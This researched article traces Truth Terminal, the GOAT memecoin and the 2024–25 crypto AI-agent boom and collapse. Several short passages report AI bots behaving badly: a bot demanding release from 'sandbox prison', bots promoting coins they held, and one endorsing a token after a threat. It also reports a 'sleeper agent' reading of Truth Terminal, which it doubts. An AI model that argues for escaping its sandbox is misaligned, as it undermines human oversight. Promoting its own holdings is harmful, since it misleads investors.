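# Andy Ayrey's influence on the crypto AI agents of 2024–25

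## How Truth Terminal came to hold money, June to October 2024

Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer in New Zealand who experiments with large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2024 he put a model of his own on the social network X under the name Truth Terminal. It is often called an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools or accounts so that it can act, for example by posting or sending payments. Truth Terminal fits that description only loosely, because nearly everything the model did went through Ayrey. In October a stranger created GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency based on the bot's posts. The bot's account endorsed it, and the total value of all GOAT passed $1 billion. Investors then bought tokens attached to other AI agents, among them ai16z, Virtuals Protocol and Zerebro, and most of that value was gone by spring 2025.

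### The Infinite Backrooms and the making of the bot

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, talking to each other with no human taking a turn. He published the transcripts on a website called the Infinite Backrooms. According to Blake Dodge of Pirate Wires, who interviewed him, Ayrey's prompts immersed one copy in talk of consciousness and self-awareness and told the other to simulate a computer, which drew that copy out of its usual assistant manner. Ayrey did this with long, strange prompts, without retraining Claude. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, at first stated that he had retrained it, and now carries a correction.

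In about 9,000 conversations, the two copies often drifted into discussing Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. One conversation produced a mock religion around "goatse", a notorious early-web shock image of a naked man stretching his anus. Ayrey and Claude wrote up this "Goatse Gospel" in a paper on religions that language models might invent. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the paper to 20 April.

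Truth Terminal itself is a different model. Ayrey made it by fine-tuning Llama 70B, which Meta lets anyone download and modify. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of texts to change how it behaves. Ayrey's texts were largely his own chats with Claude. He told Dodge that he wanted a copy of himself to keep Claude in conversation, and that a coding error gave far too much weight to the moments when he had said something Claude refused to go along with. The result was a version of his teenage self from the internet forums of the early 2000s. He told the researcher Zarinah Agnew that the whole training set was perhaps 500 megabytes (Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). According to the LessWrong reconstruction, it included about 500 of the oddest Backrooms conversations and the goatse paper.

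The bot posted for three weeks before it first mentioned goatse, in early July. *Truth Terminal* treats the delay as the behaviour of a "sleeper agent", a model whose hidden behaviour waits for a trigger. A simpler explanation also fits the facts. Goatse material was in the training texts, a user's question about "deep shitposts" came close to it, and once the word was in the bot's recent posts, the bot kept using it.

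The model received text that imitated a computer terminal, including a command for posting to X, and it produced the command along with the wording of a post. Ayrey then decided whether the post went out. "There's no unsupervised posting yet," he wrote in a mid-July message preserved in Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects "branches", or alternative continuations, and works his way towards the novel ones. This gave him a large say in the posts even when he didn't write them. Ayrey has also said that he deleted only two posts, both of which showed the original goatse picture, but that count leaves out the branches he never posted.

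The bot went public on 17 June 2024, the date of the account's first post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Dodge instead gives July, and The Information gives the spring.

### Fifty thousand dollars in bitcoin

A cryptocurrency exists as entries in a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A wallet is an address in that ledger. Anyone can send coins to a wallet without permission, but only someone who has its private key, a long secret number, can send them out.

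Truth Terminal had no wallet at first. In a podcast translated as Coinlive's *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recalled that the model's output referred to a bitcoin wallet that did not exist, and that Ayrey responded by making a real one. Ayrey confirmed in July that he had created it.

Ayrey asked the bot what it would do with $5 million and posted a picture of its answer, which Andreessen shared on 8 July with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". In the public negotiation that followed, the bot posted requests for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings", another $20,000 to $30,000 as financial security, and a token of appreciation for its creator. Andreessen agreed to a single grant of $50,000 and asked for an address. The address the bot supplied ended with the stray word "reflections", which Ayrey removed, as he admitted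 in a post quoted in Moneycessity's *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*.

Andreessen called his payment a "no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to the bot and to Ayrey, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, while headlines described a billionaire paying a machine to escape. Andreessen said $1,000 of the grant soon went to Ayrey, who in return connected the model to an image generator.

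It is unclear how much of the haggling was the model's. Blockworks' writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were also trying to get its attention. Andreessen suspected for months that a human was writing the jokes, but changed his mind after Ayrey sent him the logs of the model's conversations. The writer's guess and Andreessen's later view could both be right, because the model could have written every word while Ayrey chose which words Andreessen saw.

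The grant also attracted people interested in making money. Truth Terminal had a few dozen followers when Andreessen found it and 8,000 by the end of its first week, by Dodge's count. In its exchange with Andreessen, the bot had pitched its own token, which only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, reports that users immediately began "farming" replies from the account in the hope of qualifying to buy it. Their interest declined over the summer, but by October many traders already thought of Truth Terminal as a place where a coin might appear.

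### The night of 10 October

The coin that did appear, GOAT, was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or an internet meme. A memecoin pays no income and gives access to no service, so its price depends almost wholly on attention. People buy it because they expect others to notice it and buy after them. Making one takes minutes on a launchpad, a website that creates a new token and opens it for trading. GOAT came from pump.fun, a launchpad on the Solana network. The usual measure of such a token's size is its market value, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens.

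*Truth Terminal* gives a timed sequence, without naming the time zone:

- At 10:11 pm on 10 October the bot posted about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus".
- At 11:17 pm an X user showed the bot a newly made coin of that name, with the ticker GOAT.
- At 1:16 am Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any.
- At 1:28 am the bot's endorsement appeared.

Truth Terminal posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana," and called it a funny meme that had people excited. The Information reported that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey. That is contradicted for at least this key endorsement, because Ayrey had asked it about the coin twelve minutes earlier.

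When users worried about the stream of coin promotion, Ayrey replied that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". He was evidently sampling the model's answer more than once and finding that every continuation promoted a coin, so he does not seem to have picked out a rare answer. His next remark, that he would have to "rethink how mentions work", suggests a reason. The model read some of the replies that people sent it, and those replies were now full of traders promoting GOAT, who were in effect writing part of its prompt. The endorsement therefore had at least three sources: the goatse material in the model's training, the traders' talk of coins, and Ayrey, who asked the question and let the answer through.

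Someone who remains anonymous created the coin, though many people believed, and some still repeat, that the bot did. DL News traced the spread of the error to the following Tuesday, when a popular X account that posts alarming AI news wrote that Andreessen's AI agent had "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. Readers took this to mean that the bot had launched its own currency, and the token had doubled in value by the end of the day. Ayrey corrected them, saying that the bot "didn't actually make it" and that somebody else had made it and tagged the bot, which then endorsed it. He denied any hand in the launch. The bot contributed the name, the months of goatse posts that gave the name a following, and the endorsement.

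### The first "AI millionaire"

GOAT could not go into the bitcoin wallet because it exists on a different network. The philosopher Lazar (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that an X user invited the bot to post a Solana address so that people could send it some of the new coin. The bot replied with one. Ayrey appears to have set up this wallet too, and strangers sent GOAT to it. They had a financial motive, since a bot that visibly owned GOAT made a better story, which helped the price of the GOAT they had kept.

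The wallet ended up with about 1.93 million GOAT. Lazar puts the token's first peak at $0.52, which would make the holding worth about $1,003,600. Truth Terminal's title of first AI millionaire rests entirely on that calculation. Lazar dates the title to 20 October, but Reddit users were already using it on 18 October.

The total supply follows from another of his figures. At $0.85 a token, all GOAT together was worth almost $900 million, so there were roughly a billion tokens, and the bot's wallet held about 0.2% of them. Blockworks found about 0.3% in the bot's and Ayrey's wallets combined, which fits. With the supply known, one can work out what the same 1.93 million tokens would have been worth at each stage of the rise:

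| Stage | Market value of all GOAT | Price per token | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on pump.fun | $4,000 | $0.000004 | about $8 |
| First rally that Squiffs reported | $19 million | $0.019 | about $37,000 |
| 14 October | $150 million | $0.15 | about $290,000 |
| First peak | about $520 million | $0.52 | about $1.0 million |
| High point by 25 October | almost $900 million | $0.85 | about $1.6 million |

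At the launch price, the donated tokens that made Truth Terminal's holdings worth millions would have cost the givers only a few dollars in total. Most givers probably paid more because they bought after trading had begun, but almost all of the fortune came from the rise in the tokens' price.

It was also a fortune on paper. Market value is the price of the latest trade, which may have involved a few hundred dollars, multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. A holder who sells a large amount has to accept lower and lower offers as the willing buyers run out. This was a modest problem for the bot because its share was small, and Lazar thought that by late October the wallet could probably have sold for a good part of its stated value. But GOAT's holders as a group could not have taken out anything close to $900 million, because buyers were not offering that much money.

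GOAT's price proved fragile when the account misspelled a word. Some traders concluded that a human must be writing the posts, and within a day GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20, as BeInCrypto reported. The bot's holding lost about $386,000 on paper. Ayrey explained that language models make spelling mistakes because they predict what plausibly comes next, and the price recovered to $0.33. Buyers were evidently paying for GOAT because they believed a machine was writing the posts, and they relied on Ayrey's word for that.

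### Gifts, posts and prices

By this point, a post from Truth Terminal could raise a coin's price, so people who held coins had a reason to get one mentioned. The cheapest way to try was to send the bot some of their tokens and flood its replies, and each success showed others that this could work. On 21 October the account briefly endorsed a coin with the ticker RUSSELL, which rose 30% within hours. Dodge describes scammers and fans making thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour, donating them to its wallet and tweeting at it nonstop. Truth Terminal posted about one token after somebody threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave.

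Ayrey, who was studying how ideas spread, wrote in a comment printed by Blockworks that a coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". Anyone who repeated the joke could now profit from it. People kept donating coins to the bot. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported that a different memecoin had soon overtaken GOAT as the largest holding in the bot's wallet.

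## What ai16z, Virtuals Protocol and Zerebro took from Truth Terminal, October to December 2024

By the end of October 2024, traders who had missed GOAT could buy tokens attached to several other AI agents. ai16z was an investment fund whose public face was a chatbot imitating Marc Andreessen. Virtuals Protocol was a website where anyone could make an agent and sell a token attached to it. Zerebro was a bot that posted online and made digital art. Accounts differ on what these projects owed to Ayrey. Blockworks' *Making sense of the AI agent meta* traces the whole boom to GOAT. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) instead dates it from the new method of selling agent tokens that Virtuals introduced in October and ai16z's rapid rise in November.

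Ayrey could have influenced these projects in three ways. A developer might have reused his software or training texts, which would be the clearest influence and the easiest to document. GOAT might have prompted a developer to start a project or change plans. Dates can rule this out but can't prove it, since a project that launched in late October may have been in development for months. Or a developer might have borrowed nothing from Ayrey and still profited from investors who were looking for the next GOAT.

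### ai16z and the Eliza framework

Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, launched ai16z on 24 October 2024. The name is a pun on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. ai16z was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a pooled fund or project whose token holders vote on decisions. According to *Exclusive interview with ai16z founder Shaw* (Weilin, 2024), Walters proposed an AI version of a16z over lunch with the founder of daos.fun, a website for creating such funds. The daos.fun founder suggested the name, and they started work straight after the meal.

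The fund began small, but reports of Walters's interviews disagree on how much it raised. Notes on the *DCo Podcast* (2024) give the sum as 420.69 SOL, Solana's currency. *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw* (Yuliya, 2024), a translated interview, gives a target of 4,420 SOL, which buyers met in 20 minutes. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because one early buyer wrote that 80 SOL had bought about 17% of the tokens. Eighty SOL is 19% of 420.69 SOL but less than 2% of 4,420 SOL.

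A community summary of the first week, *ai16z Recap*, describes how the fund was supposed to invest. Anyone with enough ai16z tokens could pitch a purchase to "AI Marc", the Andreessen chatbot. The software would calculate how much money each person's tips would have made, then give more weight to people with good records, and also to those with larger holdings. At that point the developers still planned to move from tests to simulated trades, and then to real ones. By December, Walters was describing AI Marc as a closed trial with about $8 million in assets.

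AI Marc ran on Eliza, a free, open-source framework, meaning a body of ready-made code on which developers build their own agents. The project's own paper, *Eliza* (2025), presents it as an operating system for agents that work with cryptocurrency. An Eliza agent handles a message in several steps:

- A character file supplies the personality. It contains a biography, background lore, sample conversations and directions on style.
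- Components called providers add context, such as earlier conversation, token prices and the balance of the agent's wallet.
- The language model receives all this as a prompt and selects an action, such as replying or swapping one token for another.
- Components called evaluators pick out information worth keeping and store it in the agent's memory for later prompts.

Plugins add further actions. In ChainCatcher's *Top Dialogue* (2025), Walters gave the example of a bot that orders pizza. An evaluator extracts the customer's name and address from the chat, and an "order pizza" action sends them to the shop. To add a wallet, the user only has to switch on a plugin and paste in a private key. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins and noted that trading is optional, so some Eliza agents could not make transactions.

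Making a bot with Eliza is very different from how Ayrey made Truth Terminal. An Eliza user can write a personality in a text file, with no fine-tuning, and let the bot post every few hours without approving each post. Walters's bots, like Truth Terminal, used versions of Llama, but Llama was a common choice. Walters told Yuliya that Eliza spread because it logged in to X as a web browser would, which spared developers a fee of $5,000 a month for official access.

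Walters has also said repeatedly that the software came first. He described Eliza as his fifth framework, after attempts that included a simple terminal program and a Python version. "When the Meme trend emerged, my technology was ready," he said, as quoted by IQ.wiki. An earlier agent of his on Twitter had attracted little attention, and he came to think that it had needed crypto. GOAT had just demonstrated the combination of an AI agent and crypto in public, although Walters doesn't credit it.

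Walters generally says little about Truth Terminal, and in the interview that Yuliya translated, he called a different bot the turning point. A colleague known as Skely missed DegenSpartan, a crypto commentator who had left Twitter, so Walters built an imitation. The bot called memecoins scams, called Walters a fraud and demanded to be let out of "this sandbox prison". Many readers suspected that a team of humans was writing its posts, as some of Truth Terminal's readers had. The plea for freedom also sounds like Truth Terminal, but Walters attributed it to his team having told the model that it was running in a sandbox, a closed test environment. It is unclear whether the bot started posting before or after GOAT appeared.

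GOAT comes up in the same interview only as an example of a coin that a trading bot might have bought and held. In a conversation that BlockBeats published in Chinese, the host mentioned showing Truth Terminal to a waiter, and Walters answered with general remarks about how few people understand AI. He said that the technology had existed for years and that people noticed it only after the launch of one character, helped along by crypto, but he didn't name the character. The case for direct influence therefore rests on dates and resemblance, though his silence doesn't show that GOAT had no effect on him, since a founder has reasons to stress his own work.

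The case is stronger that ai16z benefited from the attention Truth Terminal was getting. On 22 October, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz released *Truth Terminal*, a podcast about Ayrey's bot. Two days later, Walters launched ai16z, a fund headed by an AI version of Andreessen. Andreessen himself replied to it on X, and ai16z had about 6,800 token holders within a week. The joke would have worked without Truth Terminal, because a16z was already famous, but Andreessen's grant had made him the best-known patron of an AI agent by the time Walters launched the fund.

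Ayrey's ideas were also circulating among the people around ai16z. The *Recap* lists a public audio discussion on 29 October that covered the Goatse Gospel, Claude Opus and the origins of ai16z, along with a proposal to preserve Opus on a blockchain in case Anthropic withdrew it. Walters shared some of Ayrey's sensibility. In BlockchainGamer.biz's *Eliza Labs’ Shaw on AI agents, building AI RuneScape and P(doom)*, he said he loves "the joke that becomes real". The joke in ai16z's name became awkward as the project grew, and in January 2025 it was renamed ElizaOS to avoid confusion with Andreessen's firm.

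### Virtuals Protocol and Luna

Virtuals Protocol launched its product before Truth Terminal had an account. Its team came from PathDAO, a gaming guild, and was making artificial companions and game characters. The product went live in March 2024, according to Kennis's *AI Agents, The Next Meta?*, an analysis for the data firm Nansen from late October of that year.

Virtuals' best-known agent was Luna, an animated singer who streamed around the clock on TikTok and talked to viewers. Blockworks calls Luna the first agent to copy GOAT's success, while Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, says Virtuals had built its agents before GOAT drew attention to them. Both are right, because the character Luna predates the LUNA token. When Shift Happens' *I interviewed Luna* (2025) dates the character's debut to April 2024 and the token's launch to October. The April date comes from the chatbot's own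 answers, which would be weak evidence alone. But Kennis reported that Luna had 500,000 TikTok followers in late October, and a character invented after 10 October could hardly have gained so many by then. Four Pillars places Luna's rise in the crypto market after GOAT's. Virtuals could therefore have copied the practice of attaching a tradable coin to a talking bot, but the bot already existed.

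Virtuals followed pump.fun, the launchpad on which GOAT began, in how it sold such coins. Each agent came with 1 billion tokens. Creating an agent cost 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, according to Forkast. The new token first traded on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase and lowers it with every sale, so trading can start before there are any other sellers. Once the token had attracted enough money, it moved to a trading pool on Uniswap, an automated exchange. *Virtuals Fun* (Eren, 2024) puts the threshold at a market value of $420,000, while Forkast gives it as about 42,000 VIRTUAL.

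A pool of this kind holds two currencies and, apart from fees, keeps the product of their quantities constant. If it contains *x* agent tokens and *y* VIRTUAL, every trade leaves *x* × *y* unchanged, and one token costs *y*/*x* VIRTUAL. Suppose a pool starts with 100 million agent tokens and 40,000 VIRTUAL, and somebody spends 10,000 VIRTUAL:

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
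| Agent tokens in the pool | 100 million | 80 million |
| VIRTUAL in the pool | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Price of one agent token, in VIRTUAL | 0.0004 | 0.000625 |
| Market value of all 1 billion tokens, in VIRTUAL | 400,000 | 625,000 |

The buyer put in 10,000 VIRTUAL, and the market value rose by 225,000. These quantities are invented, but the formula is real, and it explains how a small purchase could make an obscure agent look valuable. Selling the same 20 million tokens back would undo the whole rise.

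Virtuals charged 1% on each bonding curve transaction, according to Forkast, with 70% going to the agent's creator and 30% to a treasury. Each time users called on an agent's model, they also paid VIRTUAL into the agent's wallet. Virtuals planned for agents to spend their income on buying back and destroying their own tokens, which would support the price. But Four Pillars noted that the income and the treasuries had yet to materialise, and that most people were using the site to speculate on new tokens.

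VIRTUAL gained from all of these agents, because anyone who wanted an agent's token had to buy VIRTUAL first. Kennis recommended it as a bet on the whole sector but predicted that most individual agents would "go to zero".

Eren describes another rule on Virtuals, where the token came first and the agent gained abilities as its market value rose, including posting on X and having its own wallet. Truth Terminal, by contrast, had existed before GOAT. Virtuals buyers were therefore paying for a bot that might not yet be able to do anything in public. Eren thought the rule would help the price, since a more capable agent would attract more buyers. It could also give holders who wanted to see their agent post a reason to recruit others.

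Eren wrote on 15 November that this launchpad had been running for about three weeks, so it opened around 25 October. Users had already made 1,000 agents on it. The two weeks or so after GOAT's launch were a short time to design and build such a service from nothing, and Eren gives reasons for it that are unrelated to Ayrey. Automated traders on the earlier version had been grabbing new tokens and reselling them to slower buyers. GOAT probably brought in the customers. Kennis found that addresses that had bought VIRTUAL between mid-June and 12 October had unrealised gains of four to five times their money by late October. Some of that rise must reflect Virtuals' own news, since the launchpad opened and Luna began paying people in the same fortnight.

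Those payments, the first of which Solana Compass dates to 26 October, were Luna's main novelty. In one campaign the software sent LUNA tokens to X users who had put a wallet address in their profiles, and it later paid another agent, STIX, $1 per image for artwork. Traders had given Truth Terminal tokens to get publicity, while Luna's operators had the bot pay people for it. Luna used a planning model to choose among specialised "workers", each able to carry out a sequence of functions, including transactions.

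It is hard to establish how much of this the model decided for itself. When the interviewer asked whether Luna was autonomous or scripted, the chatbot's reply mentioned "some scripted elements" and gave a score of eight out of ten for autonomy. A language model can't reliably describe the software around it, and this one was playing a character whose makers wanted to sell tokens. According to a more informative answer later in the interview, Luna could not start a conversation or task without a prompt from a person or a "trigger event".

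### Zerebro and the Infinite Backrooms

Jeffy Yu (2024), in *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, reports fine-tuning Zerebro on "schizophrenic responses" and on conversations scraped from Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms website. Truth Terminal had been trained on some of the same material. The paper appeared on 29 October 2024, 19 days after GOAT launched, and lists OpenAI's o1 model as a co-author. It cites Ayrey's website and the goatse religion paper, and it presents GOAT as proof that AI-generated stories can move markets.

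It is unclear how much Truth Terminal influenced Zerebro, because Jeffy Yu doesn't give the number of conversations, explain where the "schizophrenic responses" came from or compare the bot's writing before and after training. There was also an incentive to advertise the connection, since Zerebro had a token to sell and a link to Truth Terminal was worth money to anyone selling one in late October 2024.

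Zerebro had a more elaborate memory than Truth Terminal, using retrieval-augmented generation. A second model converts each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a database stores it with the text. When a new message arrives, the software converts that too, finds the five stored texts with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. An old conversation about a coin can therefore resurface when somebody raises a related subject.

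The paper's code for this memory would not run as printed, because it sets up a database for lists of 768 numbers, while the embedding model it names, text-embedding-ada-002, produces lists of 1,536. The working bot must have used a different setup.

This memory cannot protect Zerebro from "model collapse", although Jeffy Yu argues that it does. Collapse happens when models are trained on the output of other models and gradually lose the rarer features of human writing. Training changes a model's internal settings, while retrieval changes only the prompt, so retrieval can make the bot's posts more or less varied but cannot prevent or cause collapse in the model. In the experiment on this point, Zerebro talked to itself and stored the results, so the experiment did not rely on human writing.

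The paper's larger thesis concerns hyperstition, a term it credits to the philosopher Nick Land for fictions that become real because people believe and spread them. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how people talk with chatbots about consciousness and religion, also calls the GOAT episode a "vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition". For a memecoin, though, the idea is close to true by definition, since a story that attracts enough buyers will raise the price for a while. A price rise alone therefore doesn't show that a bot's stories can bring about anything else.

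Jeffy Yu, Zerebro's developer, meant its token to show that a bot could create a token itself, as many people wrongly believed Truth Terminal had done with GOAT. He gave the bot a Solana wallet with a little money and connected it to a program that lets a model operate a computer through the screen. The bot then reportedly opened pump.fun, filled in the form, created the token and promoted it on social media.

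The only measured result in the paper is the token's market value, which reached $13 million. For the other experiments, the paper states that Zerebro's conversations stayed "diverse and coherent", that its posts achieved "high engagement rates" and that it sold "numerous" artworks, but it gives no counts and doesn't compare Zerebro with any other bot. The $13 million doesn't show that the bot's posts persuaded anyone, because traders were bidding up many AI-themed coins in late October. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with similar tokens launched in the same weeks without a bot to promote them.

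By December the newer projects were borrowing from one another. Walters told Weilin that he had contributed code that week to ZerePy, Zerebro's own Python framework. He said people saw Zerebro as ai16z's biggest competitor, but "we're actually partners".

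## The rise and fall of agent tokens, November 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 GOAT became the first token linked to an AI agent to pass $1 billion in market value. By the new year most traders were talking about other agents. CoinGecko's *2024 Annual Crypto Industry Report* ranks agents by their share of online discussion on 2 January 2025, and the top six were aixbt (a bot that posted about crypto markets), ai16z, Virtuals, Fartcoin, Zerebro and Griffain. Fartcoin was a second joke coin drawn from Truth Terminal's posts, launched in the same month as GOAT. CoinGecko questioned whether Fartcoin was an agent token and suggested that traders called it one to mock the category.

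### The January peak and the fall

CoinGecko valued agent tokens at $4.8 billion at the start of October 2024 and $15.5 billion at the end of December. It dates the take-off to GOAT, but the October figure is from before that token existed, so some older tokens in the category were already worth billions. VIRTUAL's price rose 7,649% in those three months. Even so, the sector made up less than 0.5% of all cryptocurrency by value.

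The largest tokens peaked in January 2025. The highs and lows below for VIRTUAL, ai16z and GOAT come from Haig's *VIRTUAL reclaims top 100 spot after 150% weekly rally*, published on the news site Cryptopolitan at the end of April 2025. The August 2026 values come from Lincoln's *Virtuals Protocol Price Reaches $0.56 (VIRTUAL)* (2026), Edgeman's *Fartcoin Self Reported Market Cap Reaches $133.76 Million (FARTCOIN)* (2026) and The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. The last figure for GOAT comes from the BBC.

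| Token | High | Low in spring 2025 | Latest figure | Loss from the high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIRTUAL | $4.61 billion, 2 January 2025 | $285 million, 7 April | $560 million, 16 August 2026 | 88% |
| ai16z | $2.53 billion, early January 2025 | $110 million, 7 April | about $305,000, August 2026 | over 99.9% |
| Fartcoin | about $2.4 billion, January 2025 | low on 11 March | $134 million, 12 August 2026 | 94% |
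| GOAT | over $1 billion, November 2024 | $36 million, 7 April | about $80 million, October 2025 | over 90% |

The ai16z project had asked holders to exchange their tokens for a new one, elizaOS, so The Defiant's ai16z figure may cover only the old tokens that nobody exchanged. Even if the true total were ten times higher, the loss would still be more than 99.8%.

Prices partly recovered in late April 2025. In one week, VIRTUAL rose 147%, ai16z 119% and GOAT 56%. Haig reports that GOAT had gained 228% since its low, but the article's values of $36.3 million and $86.3 million give a gain of 138%. Fartcoin had climbed back to $1.09 billion, close to half its peak, while GOAT was still worth less than a tenth of its peak value.

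The recovery did not last. CryptoRank reported that agent tokens fell by around 90% over 2025. The total value of all cryptocurrency fell by only 10.4% that year, according to CoinGecko's *2025 Annual Crypto Industry Report* (2026). That figure includes a crash on 10 October, when Donald Trump announced new tariffs on China.

### Why the prices moved together

The prices and dates are on record, but the causes are mostly commentators' inferences. The most common explanation is that agent tokens followed the rest of the crypto market, which rallied after Trump's election in November 2024 and fell in early 2025 as investors began to worry about tariffs.

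The wider crypto rally accounts for some of the rise. All cryptocurrency together gained 45.7% in the last quarter of 2024. If agent tokens had grown at the same rate, they would have ended the year at about $7 billion, less than half of what they reached. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the rest, because older AI-related coins lagged the market. In the same quarter, NEAR gained 7% and RENDER 6%, while FET lost 17%. Buyers either wanted agents in particular, or wanted memecoins and found agents the most exciting kind. Memecoins as a whole grew from about $20 billion to more than $100 billion during 2024.

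The wider market explains when agent tokens hit bottom better than it explains when they began to fall. VIRTUAL, ai16z and GOAT all reached their lows on 7 April 2025, days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Three unrelated tokens are unlikely to have bottomed on the same day because of problems specific to each project. But according to the dates in CoinGecko's *2025 Q1 Crypto Industry Report* (2025), VIRTUAL had peaked on 2 January, 16 days before the crypto market as a whole reached its high for the quarter. Agent tokens were therefore already falling when the general decline began, and they fell much further. Crypto as a whole lost 18.6% in the first quarter and the leading older AI coins lost about half, while VIRTUAL lost 94% between its peak and 7 April.

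Agent tokens on Virtuals moved together partly because they traded against VIRTUAL, so each token's dollar price was its price in VIRTUAL multiplied by the dollar price of VIRTUAL. A token with the same price in VIRTUAL on 2 January and 7 April would have lost 94% of its dollar value, or 97% if its price in VIRTUAL had halved. During the boom, VIRTUAL's rise had increased holders' dollar gains in the same way. The effect was weaker for tokens on Solana because they trade mostly against Solana's own currency, SOL, which lost 34% in the first quarter of 2025.

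Because new tokens were so easy to make, their number also grew quickly. Users of pump.fun had created 5.3 million by 1 January 2025, and the number created each day roughly tripled in the last quarter of 2024. CoinGecko suggests, without testing the idea, that the increase was probably due to large exchanges listing GOAT and another memecoin, MOODENG. Agents also had their own launchpads. Kennis found more than 136 agents on Creator Bid, a rival to Virtuals, within days of its opening on 22 October. Each launch added to the sector's total value but also gave buyers a reason to sell the agent tokens they held and buy the new one.

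Nearly everybody attributed the boom to attention, which is harder to assess. CoinGecko reports that its category page for AI agents received 1.2% of visits in 2024, 10.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.8% over the whole of 2025. Attention was thus highest in the quarter when prices collapsed. Many of those visitors were probably holders watching their losses or deciding when to sell. Attention had raised prices in late 2024 by bringing in new buyers, but it could not sustain prices once most of the people watching already owned the tokens.

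Income did little to support prices. On 28 April 2025 Virtuals' agents took in $120,292, their best day since 6 February. At that rate they would have earned about $44 million a year, while VIRTUAL's market value was $938 million. Some of the income probably came from fees on token trading, which would fall whenever speculation did. Haig reports the April rally alongside a new split of Virtuals' trading fees and a listing on the exchange Binance.US. Those may have helped VIRTUAL, but ai16z and GOAT rose in the same week without them.

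### "Chatbots with memecoins attached"

Critics had made most of these points before prices fell. In late 2024 a Blockworks journalist tried several agents and described the results in *Crypto AI agents are mostly old tech in new packaging*. One agent played a flatulent Roman emperor, and another recommended the token of Voyager, a crypto exchange that had long been bankrupt. An agent evidently belonging to Zerebro, whose token was worth more than $320 million, told a public chat that its own token was a good investment. The journalist concluded that many of the projects had attached a token to existing technology.

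Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called the agents "chatbots with memecoins attached", according to Cryptopolitan's *ZachXBT calls 99% of AI agent tokens scams*. He said most were "Wizard of Oz" agents, with humans working behind the scenes. That description fits Truth Terminal reasonably well, since Ayrey approved its posts. Holders of ai16z later made a similar accusation in court. Still, Qureshi thought that bots might replace crypto influencers and that agents that write software would matter most.

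ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of crypto fraud, was harsher. He wrote that 99% of the field was a scam and that it was probably worse than earlier fads, because memecoins at least "promise nothing" while agent projects tried to look legitimate. The 99% was a figure of speech, and he gave no count. He also conflated bad investments with scams, which require somebody to have deceived the buyers. Prices since then support the claim that most agent tokens were bad investments, but they can't show deception.

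ZachXBT was replying to an investor, Justin Taylor, who had asked why an agent needed a token at all when the token did nothing to make it work. Holders answered that a token gave them a stake in an AI project, paid developers who had no other income, and could give them access to the agent's services. But if access requires a fixed number of tokens, the price increases that holders hope for make the service more expensive to join and drive away customers. Another pseudonymous investor, gmoneyNFT, pointed out that by early January 2025 anyone who wanted to use aixbt's terminal had to hold about $300,000 worth of its token.

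Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* describes tokens that people spend directly on AI services, such as those of Bittensor and Render, two networks that supply computing. It puts the combined share of AI and computing tokens at roughly 1–2% of the crypto market. People can speculate on these tokens too, but buyers can also spend them on services instead of having to resell them.

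### What the boom paid for

The strongest defence of the craze is that speculators, whatever they thought they were buying, funded open-source tools and payment systems that people still use. ElizaOS, formerly ai16z, is the best test of that claim because Walters gave its software away and many other projects built on it.

Eliza Labs, the company behind the software, announced in April 2026 that it was shutting down. According to the project's log for 12 April (ElizaOS, 2026), the reasons were worsening market conditions, a treasury heading towards zero and missed revenue targets. The exchange Bitget had also dropped the token because too few people traded it. The software had therefore not found enough paying customers to support its developers, and the treasury had been covering the difference. That supports the first half of the defence, since money from the boom seems to have paid for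 programming. But by his own account, Walters had working versions of Eliza before there was a token, so that money went more towards expanding and maintaining the software than creating it.

Work on the code continued after the announcement. Developers were fixing connections to Anthropic's models and to models that run on a user's own computer, and error reports show that at least one user was still trying to run it. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026), from 24 April, describes development as highly active and mentions a new payment tool from an outside project, LemonCake. The tool issues an agent "Pay Tokens" with a spending cap and a time limit, so a faulty agent could lose only a set amount. This is more cautious than giving the software a wallet's private key, as early users of Eliza did. ElizaOS's own payment system, with identity checks and spending limits, was still being designed.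 Neither document says how many people use the framework or how much money agents send through it, so this evidence doesn't show that the boom left behind payment systems in regular use.

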